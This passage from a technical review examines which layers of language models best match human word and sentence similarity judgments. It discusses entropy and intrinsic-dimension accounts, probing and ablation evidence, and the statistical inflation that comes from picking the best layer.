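BERT also learned to judge whether one sentence follows another. *LMMS Reloaded* (2021) reviews earlier evidence that this task leaves traces of a sentence's position in BERT's final layer and distorts the similarities between words. The task is probably not the main problem, though, because RoBERTa's developers dropped it, and in Ono and colleagues' tests on SimLex-999, RoBERTa's last layer still did worse than BERT's with raw cosine and about equally well after whitening.

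### Compression in the middle of a model

Another explanation, proposed by Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) in *Layer by Layer*, is that the middle layers do well because they discard unimportant detail while keeping what matters. The researchers measure this with an entropy computed from all the token vectors of a text.

Suppose a text has $T$ tokens, and $Z$ is a table with one token vector per row. The matrix $K = ZZ^\top$ contains the dot product of every pair of rows. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ show how much of the vectors' total squared length lies in each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each by their sum, $\text{tr}(K)$, gives shares that add up to 1, and the entropy is

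$$S_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_i\left(\frac{\lambda_i}{\text{tr}(K)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Skean and colleagues mostly use the limit as $\alpha$ approaches 1, where the entropy is $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$ and $p_i$ are the shares. If four directions have equal shares, the entropy is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. If one has a share of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the entropy is about 0.17. Low entropy means that the tokens' vectors lie mostly along a few directions, which the researchers call compression.

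Researchers tested every layer on 32 tasks from a standard benchmark for text embeddings, such as sorting customers' messages to a bank, finding duplicate questions and scoring how similar two sentences are. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. In Pythia, a decoder model, entropy fell sharply in the middle layers, and it fell further in larger versions of the model.

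An image model that predicts the next patch of a picture showed the same dip, and its middle layers gave the best accuracy. Four other image models, trained without next-patch prediction, improved up to their final layers. Skean and colleagues conclude that training a model to predict what comes next causes the compression.

BERT's intermediate layers also beat its final layer, but its entropy stayed high at every layer. Compression can't explain BERT's peak, so it isn't a general explanation for peaks below the output. The evidence for Pythia is a correlation across the layers of a single model. Anything that rises or falls towards the middle of the model will correlate with a score that peaks there, whether or not it affects the score.

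Low entropy may not even mean that most tokens' vectors are compressed. Scott and colleagues cite work by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues (2025) that traces the dip in the middle layers to abnormally large values in the hidden states. These values mostly occur at the first token. If one token's vector is $M$ times as long as the others, and all the vectors are at right angles, its share is

$$p_1 = \frac{M^2}{M^2 + T - 1}$$

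With 20 tokens and $M = 100$, this is 0.998, so the entropy is close to 0 even though the other 19 vectors are as spread out as possible. Researchers can learn very little about a noun in the middle of a sentence from low entropy unless they first scale the vectors to equal length or leave out the first token.

### A phase with more dimensions

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) seem to have found the opposite of compression. They studied intrinsic dimension, roughly how many independent numbers it takes to describe where a layer's vectors lie. A crumpled sheet of paper, for example, still has an intrinsic dimension of 2.

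The method uses distances between neighbours. In $d$ dimensions, the number of points within a distance $r$ grows like $r^d$. If $r_k$ is the distance from a point to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, then, roughly,

$$\left(\frac{r_{2k}}{r_k}\right)^d \approx 2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d \approx \frac{\log 2}{\log(r_{2k}/r_k)}$$

The dimension is about 10 if a point's 40th neighbour is 7% further away than its 20th, and about 35 if it is 2% further away. The study's estimator combines these distance ratios over many points.

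The researchers fed 20-token stretches of text to five 32-layer decoders, including Llama 3, Pythia and Mistral, and kept the vector of each stretch's last token. In four of the models, the dimension rose from around layer 6 or 7, peaked, and had mostly fallen again by layer 20. In Meta's OPT, the peak lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. The peaks were much weaker when the words were in random order and absent in untrained models, so they seem to depend on processing meaningful text. Models with earlier peaks also tended to predict text better.

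During this phase, the vectors lost information about how long the text was and which words it contained. Probes for grammar and for whether a sentence made sense reached or nearly reached their highest accuracy, then mostly stayed there until the output. Information about particular words partly returned in later layers, which agrees with the token probe results of Rizwan and colleagues. Cheng and colleagues suggest that it returns because the model is preparing to output a word.

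High dimension and low entropy can occur in the same layer because the two were measured on different sets of vectors. Skean and colleagues measured how widely the tokens of one text spread, and Cheng and colleagues did so for the last tokens of thousands of texts. A layer could place the tokens of each text close together and still keep different texts well apart. Entropy also depends heavily on a few very long vectors, whereas intrinsic dimension depends on distances between near neighbours.

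Based on the high-dimensional phase, the match with human judgments should rise across layers and then level off, without falling before the output. This fits the broad plateaus for rated word properties, which researchers also found using probes. It doesn't explain why cosines match similarity ratings less well near the top of BERT, because the cosines between words can change while a probe can still recover the same information.

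One prediction about training does fit the evidence. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (Cheng and Antonello, 2024) compared model layers with recordings of people's brain activity in response to natural language. The layers that best predicted the recordings also had high intrinsic dimension. The paper gives initial evidence that this comes from composition, which means combining words into larger meanings, and not from predicting the next word. Composition took place in fewer layers as training went on. In Shani and colleagues' study of OLMo-7B, the layer that best matched human categories moved down during training.

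### A dip in the middle

In other results, the middle layers are among the worst. Rizwan and colleagues tested whether a layer captures a sentence's meaning when another sentence has nearly the same wording. Each item has an anchor sentence, a paraphrase and a distractor. For the anchor "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building", the paraphrase says that the building contains the parked motorcycle. The distractor changes *inside* to *outside*, so it shares almost all the anchor's words but means something else.

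A layer succeeds on an item if the anchor and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. If $a$, $p$ and $x$ are the anchor, the paraphrase and the distractor, and $d_\ell$ is the distance at layer $\ell$ after scaling every vector to length 1, the success rate over $N$ items is

$$\text{SR}_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(a,p,x)} \mathbf{1}\big[\,d_\ell(a,p) < \min\{d_\ell(a,x),\, d_\ell(p,x)\}\,\big]$$

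Guessing would give 1/3, because any of the three distances could be the smallest. A lower score means that shared wording makes the layer's distances less accurate than guessing.

Shared wording misled the models at every depth, although less so in the upper layers. Even models specially trained to compare texts had trouble when only an attribute or a relation changed, as from *inside* to *outside*. When vectors were averaged over the whole sentence, success often dipped in the middle layers and recovered later, whereas with the last token's vector it tended to level off there or rise slowly.

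The researchers also used the same text-embedding benchmark as Skean and colleagues. On classification, retrieval and sentence similarity, scores rose at first, fell at around 40 to 60% of the model's depth, and then recovered. The highest scores usually came in the last few layers, but not consistently in the final one.

The dip occurred where entropy was low and in the layers just above, which should have the best vectors according to the compression account. One model showed a similar dip even though its entropy stayed roughly constant across the layers. Low entropy is therefore not enough to produce a good layer, and the dip can occur without it.

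#### Models, tasks or pooling?

The two studies agree that the final layer isn't reliably the best. They disagree about how far below it the best layer is.

Rizwan and colleagues' choice of tasks probably isn't the main reason they found a dip that doesn't appear in the earlier study's main curves. They list 15 datasets for classification, similarity, retrieval and reranking. The earlier study also used ten of these, including most of the classification and similarity tasks that showed the dip. But its main curves average all 32 of its tasks, and ten of those 32 involve clustering or reranking, for which Rizwan and colleagues found no dip. A dip in the other tasks might therefore not show in the average.

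The two studies differ more in the models they tested. Skean and colleagues used BERT, Pythia, Llama 3 and Mamba, which isn't a transformer, while the later study used Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and models built for text embedding. No model was in both studies, so the depth of the best layer could simply vary between models, as it does for single words.

Pooling, which means combining token vectors into one vector for the sentence, is another plausible reason, because it changed the curves within the later study itself. Averaging has a particular weakness in layers where the first token has a huge vector. Let $c$ be that vector, the same in every text, and let $s$ and $s'$ be the sums of the remaining token vectors in two sentences. If $c$ is much longer than both and at right angles to them, then after scaling to length 1 the distance between the averaged vectors is about

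$$d \approx \frac{\|s - s'\|}{\|c\|}$$

Words that appear in both sentences largely cancel in $s - s'$. The distractor differs from the anchor by one word, so it is very close to the anchor, while the paraphrase differs by several words and is further away. Large values at the first token could therefore produce both the low entropy and the failures on the triplet test. They can't explain the dip in the token probe, which used each token's vector separately. Leaving the first token out of the average would show how much of the sentence dip remains.

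A disagreement about intrinsic dimension also involves pooling. Valeriani and colleagues found the most meaningful vectors in layers with low intrinsic dimension, not high. Cheng and colleagues point out that Valeriani's team averaged the token vectors in each sequence, whereas their own team used only the last token's vector.

### What carries over to single words

Compression, the high-dimensional phase and the dip in the middle were all found in studies of sentences or longer texts. Skean and colleagues' entropy measure can't distinguish between layers for a one-token word fed in alone, because there is only one eigenvalue. Its share is 1, so the entropy is $-1 \times \log 1 = 0$ at every layer.

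The problem of shared wording also mostly disappears, because words such as *cup* and *mug* have no tokens in common. Shared wording still matters for compounds. In Chen and colleagues' study, the Chinese words for *snow* and *snowman* shared a character, and BERT's final layer matched human ratings best. This agrees with the finding that shared wording misleads the upper layers less.

The other explanations do make predictions about single words:

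| Explanation | One-token word fed in alone | Split word, last token's vector | One average over many sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining pieces | flat | rises up to about the middle | little or no rise |
| Choosing a sense | flat | flat | little rise unless the senses stay separate |
| Preparing a prediction, in a decoder | falls near the output | falls near the output | smaller fall, because the next words partly reflect meaning |

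Direct tests on words suggest a different pattern across layers than tests on sentences. When Rizwan and colleagues trained probes to identify the sense of a word in a sentence, accuracy in two versions of Gemma 3 again dipped in the middle layers and partly recovered, but the later layers did no better than the early ones. They think the upper layers represent more of the whole sequence and less of the individual token. A researcher's forum post, *I have been poking around with LLMs, and I found some results*, describes a similar split in a 28-layer Llama 3.2 model. Properties of a single item, such as whether an apple is edible, were easiest to read from layers 2 to 7, and relations between two items from layers 8 to 12.

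The results of Linhardt and colleagues are the hardest to explain. Their decoders read each word without a sentence, so there was no context to settle its sense, and a model has usually finished joining a word's pieces by about the middle layers. Yet agreement with people kept rising until the later layers. Feed-forward networks may keep adding learned associations to the vector, which could help on a task where people often match words by association. Deleting those additions one layer at a time, as Kaplan and colleagues did for split words, would test this. Repeating the task with only one-token words would show how much of the rise comes from joining pieces.

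OpenELM and Gemma 2 are both decoders, so none of these explanations predicts why their curves differ. The low point between Gemma 2's two peaks resembles the dip that Rizwan and colleagues found for sentences, but instruction tuning flattened Gemma 2's peaks, while it barely changed the sentence curves in the first half of the models.

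## What a layer's score says about where meaning sits

If layer 9 of a model matches human judgments best, the claim that the model keeps word meanings in that layer could still mean three different things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Claim about a layer | What would support it | Studies of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning is readable there | a probe predicts human ratings of words outside its training data | linear probes for valence or concreteness |
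| The layer organises words as people do | cosines between words match human judgments without any training | SimLex-999 scores, the three-terms task |
| The model uses the meaning there | changing the layer's vectors changes the output in the expected way | activation patching, switching off units |

Where a feature of meaning appears to sit in a model may depend on the test. Ghosh and Jiang could predict a noun's concreteness from the earliest layers of four decoders. But when they subtracted the average vector for abstract nouns from the average for concrete ones, they found that concreteness lay mostly along a single direction only in the middle to late layers.

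### Low scores and hidden information

A low cosine score says very little about how much information a layer contains. Suppose we multiply every vector in a layer by an invertible matrix $A$. Nothing is lost, because multiplying by $A^{-1}$ restores the original vectors. But the dot product of two words changes from $u \cdot v$ to

$$(Au)\cdot(Av) = u^\top A^\top A\, v$$

so the cosines, and the layer's agreement with people, can change completely.

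For a one-token word fed in alone, asking which layer has the most information is not even a useful question. Every later vector is a function of the input embedding, so in terms of mutual information, for any human rating $Y$,

$$I(Y; h_\ell) \le I(Y; h_0)$$

A later layer can make information about the rating easier to extract with a simple method, such as cosine similarity or a linear probe, but it cannot contain more of that information than layer 0.

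Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2021), in *LEXFIT*, showed how much a little training can change what cosines pick up. They took BERT-base and over a million pairs of synonyms from WordNet (a database of word meanings) and Roget's Thesaurus. They fed in each word alone and adjusted the model so that synonyms got similar vectors and random pairs did not. One version of the training minimises, over a batch of synonym pairs $(w_i, v_i)$,

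$$L = -\sum_i S(w_i, v_i) + \sum_i \log \sum_{j \neq i} e^{S(w_i, v_j)}$$

where $S$ is 20 times the cosine. The first term rewards high similarity between synonyms, and the second penalises similarity between a word and the other words' synonyms.

The best version raised the correlation with English Multi-SimLex from 0.518 to 0.743, about as high as the typical agreement of one human rater with the average of the others. On SimVerb-3500, it rose from 0.289 to 0.696. The vectors were averages over layers, starting from the input embedding:

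| English Multi-SimLex, average of layers 0 to | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT before training on synonyms | 0.516 | 0.518 | 0.507 | 0.495 | 0.480 | 0.467 |
| BERT after training on synonyms | 0.588 | 0.615 | 0.642 | 0.650 | 0.717 | 0.743 |

Including BERT's upper layers made the vectors worse before the extra training and much better after it. Two passes through a list of synonyms are unlikely to have moved word meaning from one end of the model to the other, so the original curve probably didn't show where BERT stores it.

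Most of the knowledge BERT draws on after training with synonyms must have come from its original training. Vulić and colleagues gave it only 5,000 synonym pairs, none of which contained a word from the similarity tests, and it still scored 0.650. A network of the same design that started from random weights scored just 0.231, even with the full list of synonyms and five times as many passes. The synonyms probably taught BERT which part of its knowledge counts as similarity, so that *mug* moves closer to *cup* than *coffee* does.

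Still, LexFit changes the weights of the whole network, so it can't show that the top layer contained this knowledge beforehand. The same is true of *MirrorWiC* (2021), which improved BERT's vectors for words in context by fine-tuning without human labels. A fairer test of one layer keeps the model's weights fixed and changes only how researchers read the vectors.

In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) multiplied Llama 2's hidden states by weights from its "concept heads", attention heads that copy the meanings of words. They then tested analogies such as Athens − Greece + China, which should give Beijing. Accuracy was 47% with the raw hidden states and 80% with the transformed ones. The raw states already contained the information needed for the analogies, but it was mixed with information about spelling and other things that also affect cosine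 similarity.

### Switching off concreteness

A high score doesn't show that the model uses the information in that layer. A probe might predict concreteness from a pattern that no later step depends on. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to intervene in the model and see what changes.

Yao, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Do LLMs Encode Human-Aligned Representations of Semantic Concreteness?*, presented at a conference on the neurobiology of language. They identified the feed-forward units that contributed most to predicting concreteness and set their activations to zero. For comparison, they also zeroed randomly chosen units. After each intervention, they measured how well the model's concreteness ratings correlated with human ones and how well its hidden states predicted brain activity in people reading sentences. The table gives the brain results for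 the angular gyrus, a region linked to concrete concepts.

| | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human ratings, intact model | 0.472 | 0.740 |
| Random units off | 0.423 | 0.695 |
| Concreteness units off | 0.189 | 0.660 |
| Change in brain prediction, random units off | +0.004 | +0.032 |
| Change in brain prediction, concreteness units off | -0.042 | -0.010 |

The effect on Gemma's ratings is large and specific. In Qwen, switching off random units also produced more than half of the drop, so the evidence is weak. The brain results are weaker still. In Qwen, switching off the concreteness units lowered the score by only 0.010, and most of the difference between that and switching off random units comes from an unexplained improvement when the random units were off.

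The brain results also test what can still be read from the hidden states after the intervention, rather than what the model uses, because Yao and colleagues fitted a new regression to the altered states. Only the change in the ratings is evidence of use, and only in a rather unusual task. A model could use these units to rate concreteness but not to process ordinary text.

Ghosh and Jiang's steering experiment comes closer to showing how a model ordinarily uses this information. They shifted the hidden states along their concreteness direction while a model rewrote sentences, and the rewrites became more literal or more figurative. Later steps in the model evidently respond to this direction, but it is less certain that they normally depend on it, because an artificial shift can have effects that the model's own activity doesn't.

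### Other interventions on word meaning

In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) looked for feed-forward units in GPT-2 that respond much more strongly to one sense of a word, such as *bank*, than to another. They replaced each of these units' activations with its average and measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. The results cover 53 words.

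| Units replaced | Sentences with sense A | Sentences with sense B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | -0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Same response to both senses | -0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | -0.64 | -0.32 |

Replacing the units for sense B clearly harmed predictions for that sense and did little harm to predictions for the other. The result for sense A is less convincing, since replacing random units changed perplexity by a similar amount in the opposite direction. Ait Hou and Hwa intervened in all layers at once, so their test supports the claim that the model uses these units but doesn't show in which layers.

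A failed intervention is also hard to interpret. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, a 2026 paper on a modified type of language model, found that disabling one unit that separates grammatical words like *the* from content words hardly affected predictions. But removing the corresponding direction from the layer's whole output did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction. Many units carried the same information, so no single one was necessary.

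The most informative test for the question of location is by Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, because it goes layer by layer. They gave the 32-layer Llama 2 a prompt with five translated words, followed by a word to translate, such as the French for *lemon* into Chinese. They then did the following:

1. Run a second prompt in which the word to translate is the German for *book*.
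2. Save the vectors of that word's last token at layer $j$ and every later layer.
3. Put them in place of the vectors for the French word, at the same layers.
4. Check whether the model now produces the Chinese word for *book* or for *lemon*.

The model produced *book* when the replacement began at any layer from 0 to 15, but still produced *lemon* when it began at layer 16 or later. By layer 16, attention had copied the concept to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, and the vectors at the word itself no longer affected the translation.

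This result sets an upper limit on the layers at which the model reads the word's position. It doesn't identify a single layer below that limit, because a replacement that begins at layer 0 also replaces layers 1 to 31. Llama 2's best layers for words in context, 6 to 11, are below the limit. A layer above 16 could match human judgments at the word's position, but the model would not be using that vector to translate. Meaning has a position in the text as well as a depth in the network, and scores measured at a single position cover only the depth.

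Replacing the vectors with an average over several language pairs worked even better than using one pair, which suggests that the model represents the concept in much the same way in different languages. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, repeated the averaging with nouns from Multi-SimLex in EuroLLM, a smaller multilingual model. They also read the translations and found that in some apparent improvements, the model had only switched to a different sense of the word. For example, the French *avocat* can mean lawyer or avocado, and the averaged vectors changed the translation from *avocado* to the expected *attorney*. The model may have represented both meanings before the intervention.

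Multi-SimLex also has human similarity ratings for these nouns, so researchers could score every layer of EuroLLM against those ratings and compare the scores with the effect of replacing vectors at each layer. This would show directly whether the layers that best match the ratings are the ones the model uses.

### The best of many noisy scores

Most studies score every layer on a dataset and then report the highest score on that same dataset, which makes the best layer look better than it is.

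Imagine a model whose layers have no relation to human ratings at all, so that every true correlation is 0. Each measured score is then just sampling error, with standard error $\sigma$. If the errors of any two layers correlate at $r$, the expected highest score among $n$ layers is about

$$E[\max] \approx c_n\,\sigma\sqrt{1-r}$$

where $c_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.67 for 13 layers, 2.08 for 33 and 2.43 for 81. For one layer, it is 0. The table applies this to two datasets, counting the input embedding as a layer.

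| Layers compared | RG65, independent errors | RG65, $r = 0.9$ | SimLex-999, independent errors | SimLex-999, $r = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 33 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 81 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

So a useless 32-layer model could appear to have a layer that correlates with RG65 at 0.26. Neighbouring layers share most of their content, so the columns with correlated errors are more realistic. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) proved a more general limit on this inflation. The limit grows with $\sqrt{\log n}$ and holds even when the errors aren't independent.

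Choosing the highest score also makes it very likely that some layer will beat the final one. If all 13 layers of BERT-base were equally good, the final layer would come first only about 8% of the time. The final layer is seldom the best, but this alone is weak evidence that it is worse, and the size of the gap matters much more. In English BERT on Multi-SimLex, the final layer scores 0.123 below the best layer, and selection would explain only about 0.04 of that gap even if the layers' errors were independent. But selection could explain the best layer's whole lead of 0.010 over the input embedding, even if the errors were correlated at $r = 0.9$.

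### Choosing a layer on other data

The standard remedy is to choose the layer using one set of words and score it on another. In the imaginary model, the chosen layer's errors on the new words are unrelated to why it was chosen, so its expected score falls back to 0.

*Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) shows how much a layer's score can depend on the data used to choose the layer. The study compared 24 models with brain recordings of people thinking of unusual uses for objects. It chose each model's best layer using four-fifths of the participants and scored that layer on the rest. The median loss was 33% of the original score. A peak should survive the change of participants unless it was noise. A Qwen 2.5 model with 72 billion parameters fell only from 0.565 to 0.557, while the smallest Gemma 3 fell from 0.278 to 0.011.

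*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026) found a smaller average effect in models of electrical brain activity. Choosing the layer by its test score raised the peak by 0.034 on average. In 9 of 36 comparisons, it reversed the result of comparing the peak with the output layer.

Neither study used word ratings, and the problem is probably milder for large sets of them. Gröger and colleagues suggest a check that needs no second dataset. Researchers shuffle the human ratings, rescore all the layers, record the highest score, and repeat this many times. If the real maximum is well above the shuffled ones, some layer is related to the ratings, which is rarely in doubt for SimLex-999. Resampling the word pairs and counting how often each layer scores higher would be a more useful test of whether layer 5 really beats layer 4.

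Another solution is to choose the layer using other datasets. *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection* (2026), which detects false answers, chose the layer on five sets of questions and applied it unchanged to a sixth. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) chose a pair of layers on 1,024 images with captions and kept it for much larger collections. This is a stricter test than splitting one dataset, because the layer has to suit a new task as well as new items. For word similarity, the datasets would need to be separate, so a layer chosen on SimLex-999 couldn't be tested on Multi-SimLex, which overlaps with it.

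Held-out data can't make a flat curve informative, however. *Model Internal Sleuthing* trained probes to identify a word's inflection, such as whether a noun is plural, and its lexeme, the dictionary word it belongs to. These are the accuracies for BERT-base:

| Layer | Inflection (%) | Lexeme (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.1 | 90.6 |
| 3 | 97.8 | 88.8 |
| 6 | 98.3 | 80.8 |
| 9 | 97.5 | 71.9 |
| 12 | 96.0 | 62.9 |

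The inflection probe scores highest at layer 6 but does nearly as well at layers 3 and 9, so it would be misleading to say that BERT handles inflection at layer 6. For a curve this flat, a range of layers that score about equally well is a better summary than a single layer. The lexeme curve supports a much stronger claim about location, because accuracy falls by more than a quarter from input to output.

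Even a well-tested peak in the layer scores may reflect something narrower than word meaning. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) removed concreteness from models' vectors and concluded that concreteness implicitly drives much of the models' agreement with people. A layer could score well largely because it separates concrete words like "apple" from abstract ones like "justice", as people do, even if it arranges the words within each group quite differently.

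### The final layer and larger models

Many researchers use the last layer by default, which can distort comparisons between models. Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026) point this out about their own results in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*. They trained nine decoders with 1 to 8 billion parameters to predict any suitable synonym instead of one exact word. To test them, they averaged each sentence's final-layer token vectors and compared the cosines between sentences with human similarity ratings.

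The new training improved agreement with human judgments, but larger models generally scored slightly lower than smaller ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models may represent meaning more strongly in their intermediate layers, which the final-layer vectors would miss. They did not test this suggestion and used the final layer to keep their results comparable with earlier work. Very large values at the first token could also lower the scores, since the average includes that token.

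Results for words in context give their explanation some support. Rivière and Trott scored every layer of the Pythia models they tested and found that larger models matched human judgments better. If they had used only one layer, they might have seen a weaker trend or none.

But scoring every layer and keeping the best creates the opposite bias, favoring larger models because they usually have more layers and so more chances of a high score. The study of creative thinking tested for this by also choosing each model's layer on other participants. Model size correlated with the match to brain activity at 0.55 using the best layer and at 0.56 using the layer chosen on other participants, so the larger models' advantage in that study did not come from having more layers to choose from. Zhang and colleagues' models could be compared in the same way, by choosing each model's layer on some of the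 nine sentence datasets and testing it on the others.
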